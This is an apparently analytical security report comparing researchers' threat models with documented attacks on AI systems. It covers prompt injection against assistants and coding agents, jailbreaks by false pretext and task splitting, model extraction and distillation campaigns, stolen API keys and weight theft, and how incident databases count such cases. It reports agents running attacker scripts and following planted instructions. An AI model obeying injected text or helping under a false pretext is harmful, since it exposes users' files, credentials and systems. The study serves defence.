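Researchers have published many more ways to hijack an assistant than attackers are known to have used. The best-known example is EchoLeak, from June 2025, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and documents. A single email could make Copilot send out the recipient's files without the recipient clicking anything. Hive Security calls it the first such attack demonstrated on a production AI system and gives its official severity as 9.3 out of 10, which measures the harm an attacker could do, not how many have tried.

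A flaw's severity can also depend on one user setting. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, that let any other extension in the same browser fake a user's click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The security company that found the flaw rated its severity high by default and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking".

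AWS has confirmed similar problems in Amazon Q. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes malicious files that could cause commands to run without a person's approval. The later attack in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) required the user to first mark a malicious project as trusted, which makes it harder, although developers often open other people's projects.

Attacks on coding agents can succeed without triggering a warning. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test in which a project's README, the introductory text that almost every project has, mentioned a script. The agent treated running the script as part of its job and did so without asking. Earlier attacks had used settings files, which make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ask whether the user trusts the folder. Claude Code had also stopped a cruder attack, in which a library's own maintainer planted an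 instruction to delete all the code.

Researchers have tested two attacks outside the laboratory. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Tenet sent fake bug reports containing a suggested fix, and that agents at more than 100 companies ran the harmless test program it recommended. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who registered package names that software companies mention in their documentation but that nobody had claimed. Agents including Claude and Codex then installed the packages. This second attack needs no injected instruction, because the agent already trusts the package name.

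These tests are better evidence than a demonstration on the researcher's own machine, because the companies had chosen the agents' permissions themselves. The tests still don't show that any criminal has done the same.

### How often injection works

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review backed by 30 countries, compiles the attack success rates that AI developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell over time, but an attacker who could try ten times still succeeded about half the time. The update also cites a study that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers, but the success rate can't be calculated without the number of failures.

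The number of tries matters a great deal. If each try had the same, independent chance *p* of working, the ten-try figure would give:

```
1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5,  so p ≈ 0.067

 1 try:     7%
10 tries:  50%
50 tries:  97%
```

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than calculated, and one who repeats the same failed text will do worse. Still, the calculation shows why a model that resists 93% of single attempts may be safe enough for reading one email from a stranger, but not for an assistant like Cline's, where anyone could open as many issues as they liked.

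More recent figures come from tests of particular attacks. In Forever's tests with the AGENTS.md file, Codex ran the attacker's command more than 90% of the time, according to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), and Claude Code did so about half the time, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. In Khan's tests on his copy of Cline's project, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the attacker's instructions every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried.

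These rates are much higher than 7% per try, probably because of where the text appears. Agents are supposed to obey an instruction file, and installing a missing tool is a normal part of programming. The rates also come from people who had already found a working attack, so the figures aren't averages over all the attacks someone might try.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that training has made Gemini significantly better at ignoring planted instructions, but gives no rates. Google also uses fixed rules outside the model, such as asking the user to confirm an action and limiting which tools can run after one another. Bankrbot's deleted rule was also a fixed rule outside the model. Such rules don't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, but a confirmation only helps if it is switched on and somebody reads it.

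### Benchmark attackers and real ones

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how the company builds an attacker for its own tests. An assistant can read and send email, and the user has mentioned a passport number or something similar earlier in the conversation. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private detail to the attacker. Set beside the three cases in which an attacker did make an AI system act, it looks like this:

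| | Google's test | Cline | Bankrbot | Nx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Private details | Publishing passwords | Cryptocurrency | Passwords and wallets |
| Knowledge | The assistant's responses, sometimes with probabilities | The assistant's public settings and a researcher's tests | Probably that Bankrbot acted on Grok's replies | Which AI tools developers use |
| Capabilities | Writes an email | Opens issues | Posts on X | Runs code on the victim's machine |
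| Strategy | Automated search over many rounds | Copies a tested attack | Disguises the order | Tries three prompts |
| Part attacked | The model | The model, then the build system | The link between two agents | AI tools on the victim's machine |

Google's attacker, like those in the Cline and Bankrbot cases, can only supply text the system will read, and this is the most important similarity. Like most outsiders, it also doesn't know what the user has said.

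The attacker in Google's tests has stronger ways to search for text that the assistant will obey. In two of Google's three methods, the attacker learns how likely the assistant was to obey each version and uses this to improve the text. One of these methods adds random fragments of text and keeps whatever raises the probability. An outsider using a commercial product doesn't normally see these probabilities, and none of the attackers in these cases is known to have searched this way. The third method uses only the assistant's written responses, which is closer to what a patient criminal could do. When a product's settings are public, a criminal can also test attacks on a copy, as Khan did.

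The real attackers could do more outside the model than the attacker in Google's test. The Nx attackers already controlled the victim's machine, and whoever attacked Cline moved from the model to the build system, which held the valuable passwords. Google's test ends when the assistant sends the email. It also fixes the assistant's permissions in advance, whereas a real attacker can search thousands of public projects for one whose owner has given an agent shell access.

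## Copying, stolen accounts and bypassed safeguards at frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also face attackers who use their services much as customers do. Some train a rival model on the answers, and others want help with a crime. Unlike outside researchers, the developers can read the queries, but they choose which cases to publish.

### How researchers copy a model

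Model extraction means copying a model through its answers. Researchers who study it count the queries and measure the copy's accuracy on the task and its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included.

The toy phishing filter from the first section has three weights and a bias, so an attacker who sees exact scores can copy it perfectly with four queries:

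```
Input (a, b, c)   Score   Result
(0, 0, 0)         −0.2    bias = −0.2
(1, 0, 0)          0.8    weight of a = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1
(0, 1, 0)         −2.2    weight of b = −2.2 + 0.2 = −2
(0, 0, 1)          0.3    weight of c = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5
```

Every answer from a large neural network depends on all its parameters together, so most attackers settle for a copy that behaves similarly. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 attacked image classifiers, and 38 of those used the same set of small images, CIFAR-10. Few of the 47 defined a threat model, and some that did never tested it, so the team inferred most of the assumptions from the experiments. The least studied attackers have data on the same subject as the target's data but from a different source, although the team thinks this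 may be the most practical case.

Newer work copies language models. *MapSteal* (2026) trained small Qwen models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, mainly in medicine and cybersecurity, and the gains varied by subject.

### One layer for under $20

In 2024 researchers recovered actual parameters from commercial language models. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token it could produce next. There are far more tokens than hidden numbers, so the scores can't vary freely. Suppose that a model has two hidden numbers and four tokens, and an attacker sends three random prompts:

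```
Prompt 1:   3   1   4    5
Prompt 2:   1   2   3    0
Prompt 3:   5   0   5   10   = 2 × (row 1) − (row 2)
```

The third row is a mixture of the first two, and so is every later row. The attacker keeps sending prompts until each new row is a mixture of earlier ones, and the number of independent rows gives the size of the hidden state. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method gave 2,047 for an open model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The same rows reveal the final matrix, up to a transformation that the attacker can't determine.

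Commercial services returned scores only for the likeliest tokens but let customers raise the score of any token, so an attacker could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising different tokens in turn. With OpenAI's approval, researchers used this method to extract the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the size of the hidden state, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

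The attack recovered real parameters without inside knowledge, but only from one layer, which can't generate answers on its own. A competitor who wants a model that writes good code would find the full model's answers more useful.

### Millions of exchanges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

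Later reports gave larger figures. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) describes a June 10 letter in which Anthropic told US senators about a campaign by operators linked to Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the counts from a report Anthropic published in September. The counts cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily rates.

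| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
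| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so they can't be added. The June letter also put the number of fake accounts at about 25,000, which makes it possible to work out how busy each one was:

```
28.8 million / 25,000 accounts = 1,152 exchanges per account
1,152 / 45 days                = about 26 a day
```

A programmer could easily send 26 messages in a day, so a limit on each account would do little against such a campaign.

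Anthropic says that the laboratories bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers. Most of the prompts were unremarkable, such as one that told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. Other prompts had Claude grade answers so that its grades could be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

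Set beside the two kinds of research, the campaigns look like this:

| | Papers on image classifiers | Recovery of one layer | Reported campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A copy that matches the original | The layer and its size | Selected skills for a new product |
| Knowledge | Sometimes the training data or the design | Only the service's answers | The answers, and experience of training large models |
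| Capabilities | A fixed number of queries | Detailed scores for tokens | Thousands of accounts, millions of exchanges |
| Strategy | Train a substitute on the answers | Algebra on the answers to random prompts | Write prompts that draw out the wanted skill |
| Part attacked | The model | The model | The model, and the checks on who may use it |

Researchers' threat models match real attacks more closely for copying than for most other attacks in this report. In both research and practice, the attacker queries a model and trains on its answers, without needing access to its internals. But researchers mostly try to use fewer queries, while the real campaigns put their effort into getting more accounts.

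The counts come only from Anthropic, which attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from industry partners. It published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the counts. Anthropic has a reason to stress the size of the problem, because it competes with the laboratories it accused and has lobbied for limits on selling advanced chips to China. In the same post, it argued that people wrongly take the laboratories' progress as a sign that those limits don't work. Still, inventing an accusation against a named company in a letter to the Senate would be risky.

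Some of the exchanges may also have been ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so even a programmer there who only wants help with a bug has to break its rules to use it. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts were unlike normal use.

### Six companies named by US agencies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. According to the agencies, the companies reach the models through cloud providers, services that combine many models, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies also say that teams of developers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and that the companies' software switches to another route if one closes. The companies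 allegedly test the answers for signs that the model's developer has tampered with them.

The agencies also made the stronger claims that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns and that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They based the second claim on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much the data improved their models.

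Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then their dates for the campaign are wrong.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In its statement, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. It did not mention fake accounts. Four of the named companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, did not immediately respond, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*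 (2026). Earlier, in June, an expert quoted in the state-run Global Times accused Anthropic of trying to hold back a competitor (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

The American and Chinese governments are partly arguing about different things. Distillation itself isn't illegal, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In July talks, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

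### How much does distillation explain?

In the more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that Reuters examined, distillation is done openly and often on a small scale. In one 2024 paper, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

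*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) explains why the effect of copying could be limited. Much of a current model's skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to be the model's own, so another model's answers can't replace them. Copied answers mainly help at the start, when the model solves too few problems to learn from. DeepSeek successfully trained one early reasoning model without them, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, which also trains on other models' answers, so he has an interest in the practice too.

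Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, responded to the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, compared with 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's training sets. Lambert thought that many tokens could meaningfully improve a model, but called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

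The later figures weaken the point about DeepSeek. Under the same assumption, its 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July would come to between 120 and 300 billion tokens. Lambert's broader argument in *How distillation is used today* doesn't depend on the count. He argues that the effect is shrinking as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

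The US agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks the timing makes any effect from that data unlikely. The agencies may have seen records that he hasn't, but they published none.

Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation is still worrying because a company that saves on development can undercut the one that paid for it, and because a copied skill gives the copier a better start on the next model as AI does more of the research on AI. These concerns can hold even if distillation explains only a modest part of the progress so far. It has probably shortened the work on particular skills, such as coding with tools, but nobody has shown by how much.

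### Spoiling the copy

A developer can also make its models' answers less useful for training other models. Copiers value the reasoning trace most, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers summaries of these traces for some models, which explains why DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

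In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite the traces so that the answers stayed correct but a student model learned much less from them. They could also plant a watermark in the traces and detect it in a model trained on them, with almost no false alarms. Testing for such a watermark could give outsiders the evidence that the 2026 accusations lack.

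Researchers have tested these defences mostly against weak attackers. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, the attacker in most papers sends each prompt once and trains on the unedited responses. One defence steers the model towards words that a model trained on its output would learn badly from. Its designers tested it with 5,231 mathematics problems, while the campaign in Anthropic's June letter involved about 5,500 times as many exchanges. The defended model's answers often contained repeated passages, and an attacker who deleted these before training recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy without sending more queries. The paper therefore recommends stating how many queries an attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and which features of the service they can use.

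According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in an October update that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99% while mistakenly blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These results are early, and Anthropic can measure the effect only on distillers it recognises.

### Stolen and resold access

The proxy services sell access through accounts opened under false pretences. Other sellers use the accounts of real customers. Criminals get the access keys to these accounts from published code, badly secured servers and tampered versions of packages such as LiteLLM.

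The best-documented case comes from a lawsuit that Microsoft filed in Virginia in December 2024. Microsoft alleged that a group had collected customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service, written software that let other people use those keys to generate images, and sold the access. The software also helped users get around the filters that block harmful images. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are Microsoft's claims in a civil case, but it made them in court and could draw on its own logs.

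Stolen access can be expensive for the victim. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who had stolen a company's cloud passwords and were checking which AI models the account could use. Sysdig estimated that a thief who used the account up to its limits could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges, though no one actually suffered that loss.

Papers on extraction and evasion usually treat queries as the attacker's main expense. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't pay for queries, which appear to come from a customer the provider already trusts. The number of queries is limited by the victim's spending cap and how long the bill goes unnoticed, rather than by the price of a query.

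### Talking a model into it

People who want a model's help with a crime have to get past its training to refuse such requests and the provider's filters. Published cases describe methods similar to those con artists use.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. The same month, Google described a user who was refused help with hacking, then got it by claiming to be taking part in a security competition. In June 2025, OpenAI reported on a malware writer who opened a new account for each conversation, asked for one improvement to the code, and then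 abandoned the account.

These methods work because the requests would often be reasonable if the attacker's story were true. For example, security companies test their customers' systems, but a model has no reliable way to check who is asking. Splitting a task also hides its purpose from any filter that checks one message or one account at a time.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients on open models to compute strings of apparently meaningless characters that made several commercial chatbots comply with forbidden requests when added to them. None of the three companies' accounts describes an attacker who computed such a string. The reported attacks do resemble jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, of which Iyer and colleagues counted 108 types. The attackers in these cases rephrased a request by hand until it worked, a process that researchers have mostly automated.

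Providers can spot strings of gibberish in their logs more easily than researchers could find altered phishing pages by eye. But providers can describe only the users they catch, and misuse is hardest to tell from honest work when the user has a convincing pretext. No one's reports cover people who run open models on their own computers.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. Only one of the cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards could explain that, but so could higher prices, fewer users or undetected misuse. A company also has more reason to publish the cases it stopped, which advertise its vigilance, than the ones it missed.

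### Stolen weights

The most complete way to copy a model is to steal its weights, the file of learned parameters. Anyone with that file can run the model without an account and train away its refusals.

By the end of 2025, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that an intruder had copied the weights of its best model. The 2026 accusations against Chinese companies concern the models' answers, not their weights. Some weights have leaked after developers shared them. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after the company had shared it with approved researchers, and in early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older model. In 2022 an intruder broke into NovelAI, a small company, and its image generator appeared online.

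Theft of weights would be the kind of attack least likely to become public. A government that had stolen a model would gain most by using it secretly. The original would keep working, so the developer might not notice the theft, and a developer that did notice might not disclose it. In 2023 an intruder read OpenAI employees' discussions on an internal forum. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the New York Times reported the breach more than a year later. According to the newspaper, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

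The size of the file offers some protection only if somebody is watching the network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second could transfer in about 22 hours.

The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that the accused laboratories did not have Claude's weights, since a laboratory with the weights would have little need for 25,000 accounts. They are not evidence about whether intelligence services had the weights, since those services might not share what they had stolen.

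## What incident databases count, and what they miss

Most of the cases described so far became public because a victim, a security company or a journalist chose to write about them. Incident databases collect such accounts. They are useful for finding examples, but people also use them to judge which attacks are common, and those judgments depend on who adds to the databases and what counts as an entry.

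### Who enters what

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases, and reviewers check each one by hand. The database covers far more than security, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental harm, and many entries involve no attacker.

In 2022, a keyword search of the database's more than 1,600 reports for attacks on machine learning found two matches for one term and six for another. These low counts fit other evidence that such attacks are rarely documented, but the search is a weak test because journalists seldom use researchers' vocabulary. An article about a fraudster who fooled a face scanner with a mask probably wouldn't contain the words "adversarial example". A keyword search is therefore most likely to miss the simple attacks that real attackers seem to prefer.

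MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers only attacks on AI. It illustrates them with case studies, but in many of these the attacker was a researcher.

OWASP assembled the newest collection for the 2026 edition of its Top 10 list of risks in applications built on language models. The collection contains 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Vulnerability databases list known software flaws, whether or not an attacker ever used them, but OWASP (2026) describes its collection as "thousands of real-world AI security incidents".

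Some databases use the word "incident" loosely. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries, has a column for CVE numbers, which identify known software flaws. Some of its entries are therefore probably flaws that nobody has exploited.

### Eight "real-world" attacks

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris tested how well the label "real-world" fits published cases. An attack qualified if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that did not want it, and the attacker intended harm. They took most of their cases from ATLAS and added some well-known papers that described their attacks as practical. They left out cases with no other detailed source and cases in which people did everything by hand, such as the abuse of Microsoft's Tay chatbot.

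They then looked for six reasons to discount the risk:

1. The attacker had an easier way to get the same result.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. Ordinary security measures could largely prevent it.
4. It took place only in an academic setting, with curated data.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or live system, but without malice.
6. Outsiders found the weakness and reported it to the company, which fixed it.

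| Case | Reasons that apply |
|---|---|
| Text strings that made the Cylance antivirus product accept malware | 6 |
| Copying a machine translation model through its answers | 2, 4, 5 |
| A facial recognition service that left its training data and code open to anyone | 6 |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | 1, 2, 4 |
| Getting past Proofpoint's spam filter by training a copy of it | 2, 6 |
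| Fraud against a Chinese tax office with deepfaked faces | 3 |
| Microsoft's Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None |
| A sound that fools a voice-based login | 2, 3, 4 |

Six of the eight cases were research or reports of a weakness. In the Bing case, Microsoft denied copying results in the way Google described, and neither company needed machine learning for what it did. In the only clear crime, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to fool the face recognition that the tax office used to approve invoices, and took $77 million.

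The hat is an example of the second reason. Someone who wants to avoid recognition gains little from a conspicuous patch on the forehead, because a guard who sees it knows the wearer is hiding their identity. The spam filter was only one part of Proofpoint's system, and the other parts still worked.

Some of the reasons do not cast doubt on the threat. The sixth includes the concession that criminals would have the means and the motive. The third is about what would have stopped the attack, but the thieves in the tax office case still got the money.

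The proportion of six in eight is also weak evidence about ATLAS as a whole, because the team both removed cases and added papers. They left out attacks done by hand, including one of the best-documented cases of poisoning, because they were asking when a company needs a model hardened against attack. They concluded that most companies don't need one.

Their argument about copying has held up poorly. They doubted that anyone would steal a model, since building one might be easier and a copy would always lag behind the original. They also calculated that copying a translation service with over 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, once for each pair of languages. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting millions of exchanges a month from companies that it accused of copying Claude. Those companies needed only the model's skill at particular tasks. In 2023 the databases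 contained almost nothing to suggest this kind of copying.

### What journalists see and what companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) compared incidents from the AI Incident Database with AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws and with papers from four leading security conferences. They extracted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them to companies on a list of 264 vendors. Most of the public incidents concerned content safety, which includes harmful output, while vendors and academics mostly dealt with technical weaknesses.

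Incident databases depend on what journalists and users notice. Outsiders can see that a chatbot has insulted someone, but not that a competitor has copied a model. The mismatch between recorded incidents and the attacks researchers study therefore partly reflects what they can observe, and doesn't by itself show that researchers study the wrong problems.

The vendors' policies affect the other kind of database. A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the vendor, and the report may lead to a public entry. Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for such reports, and only 48 mentioned AI in their policies. Acceptance varied by type of problem:

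| Problem | Policies that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as access to private data | 91% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | 17% |

These percentages are probably based on at most the 48 policies that mention AI, so a few companies could change them noticeably. Still, their order suggests that a vulnerability database will contain more data leaks than successful jailbreaks, even if jailbreaks are far more common. Researchers can publish a finding that a vendor rejects, but that finding is less likely to get an official entry.

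### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP's earlier lists relied on expert judgement alone. For the August 2026 edition, the project also built classifiers to sort its 7,714 records and found that 6,639 of them (86%) contained enough detail. Practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of each risk's weight, and the records one-quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

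| 2026 | Risk | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency: more tools, permissions or freedom than the task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption: use that runs up costs or blocks the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure: leaks of the system prompt and other unseen text | 7 |
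| 9 | Weaknesses in the search that retrieves documents for the model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling: other software trusts what the model writes | 5 |

Votes and records disagreed most about two risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on the records alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that misinformation ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the records. Misinformation usually needs no attacker, so it is a poor guide to what attackers do, though it may still belong on a list of risks.

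The ranking also depends on the choice of sources. Adding more records from the database of AI harms would probably move misinformation up the list, even if nothing had changed in practice.

The weights don't fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. Invicti says that votes and records fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, so suppose that both put it second. Prompt injection came first in the votes and eleventh or lower in the records. A weighted average of the two ranks, where a lower number is better, would give:

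```
Prompt injection:      0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5
Information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2  = 2.0
```

Prompt injection would have lost first place if OWASP had combined ranks. OWASP may have combined scores instead, in which case a big enough lead in the votes could have made up the difference. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 weighting determined every place, but Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect".

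### The defence effect, in invented numbers

OWASP says fewer successful prompt injection attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard against them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's document as saying that the public count "understates the risk".

This can certainly happen. The number of records depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed and how many of the successes somebody records. All the numbers in this table are invented:

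| Class of attack | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| B | 100 | 30% | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| C | 20 | 50% | 10 | 20% | 2 |

In the database, B looks more than seven times as common as A, although attackers attempt A a hundred times as often. A company that saw only the records might move staff from defending against A to defending against B. If its weaker defences against A let that attack's success rate rise to 1%, 100 attacks would succeed and 20 would be recorded, more than for B. This is the danger OWASP has in mind.

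But class C also has two records, like class A. Half the attempts succeed, but the count is low because few attackers are interested enough to try. Moving staff away from it might do little harm for now. Classes A and C look the same in the database because it contains only the last column.

Better reporting would not necessarily close the gap in records. Even if every successful attack in class A became public, A would have ten records, still fewer than B.

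### Other reasons for a low count

If defences are keeping the number of recorded attacks low, defenders must have stopped many serious attempts. Scans of web pages found few such attempts, but they didn't cover email or shared documents, where defenders may have blocked many.

The defences also don't look strong enough to explain such a low count on their own. Attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, successful attacks should be getting easier to find. The count could still be low if limits on what a model can do, which OWASP recommends, stop most attacks after the model has been fooled. But many companies would need to have such limits already, and the rise of excessive agency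 from sixth place to third on OWASP's list suggests that many don't.

Some of the missing cases may be under other headings. Prompt injection is a method of attack, whereas sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency describe what goes wrong afterwards. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email and the assistant sends out a confidential file. A short public report may mention only the leaked file, and a classifier would reasonably file the incident under disclosure. Cline's case could count as prompt injection, excessive agency or a supply-chain compromise, depending on which step the report emphasises. In the invented example, if 13 of class B's 15 records went under another heading, B would also be left with two.

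This explanation fits the ranking well, because the votes and the records agreed closely on those two risks, disclosure and excessive agency. OWASP could check it by rereading a sample of the records in both categories and counting the incidents that began with planted text. The 1,075 records without enough detail to sort might also include injections, since victims can't report how an attack began if they don't know.

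Secrecy probably lowers the count for every kind of attack, so it can explain why prompt injection ranks so low only if it hides injections more than other attacks. There is some reason to think it does. An assistant that obeys a planted instruction uses permissions its owner gave it, so its logs may look normal. A company that fixes the problem on its own servers has no update for customers to install and less reason to publish an entry.

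New laws may do little to fill the gaps in incident databases. Since September 11, 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. But a model's general tendency to follow instructions in its input is hard to report as a flaw in one product, and *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reporting duty as aimed at other kinds of problems.

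The remaining possibility is that few criminals have tried seriously, as in class C. The public cases support this for the period the records cover. The theft through Grok and Bankrbot, the attack on Cline and a few payment traps stand out partly because there are so few others. If criminals have held back because deceiving people is still profitable, as Proofpoint suspects, the count could rise quickly when more agents can spend money or send files, even if defences don't weaken.

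There is more evidence that incidents are misfiled and that serious attackers are scarce than that defences are keeping the count low, although all three could be true. Invicti, which sells security testing, takes the low count as proof that "the defenses are working". By that reasoning, any count would support a risk that practitioners already fear, because a high count would show that it is dangerous and a low one that they are containing it. A count of blocked attempts would test Invicti's claim, and the companies that run the largest assistants and email services are best placed to publish one.

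## How to set priorities when the evidence disagrees

Companies that run frontier models have to decide where to assign their security staff before anyone knows how common each attack is. Apruzzese's group would start with the low-effort attacks criminals already use. Raff's group would put most of the money into controls outside the model, and OWASP would limit what a model can access in case it is fooled. It may also be worth preparing early for rare attacks that would do permanent damage.

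### Start with the attacks criminals already use

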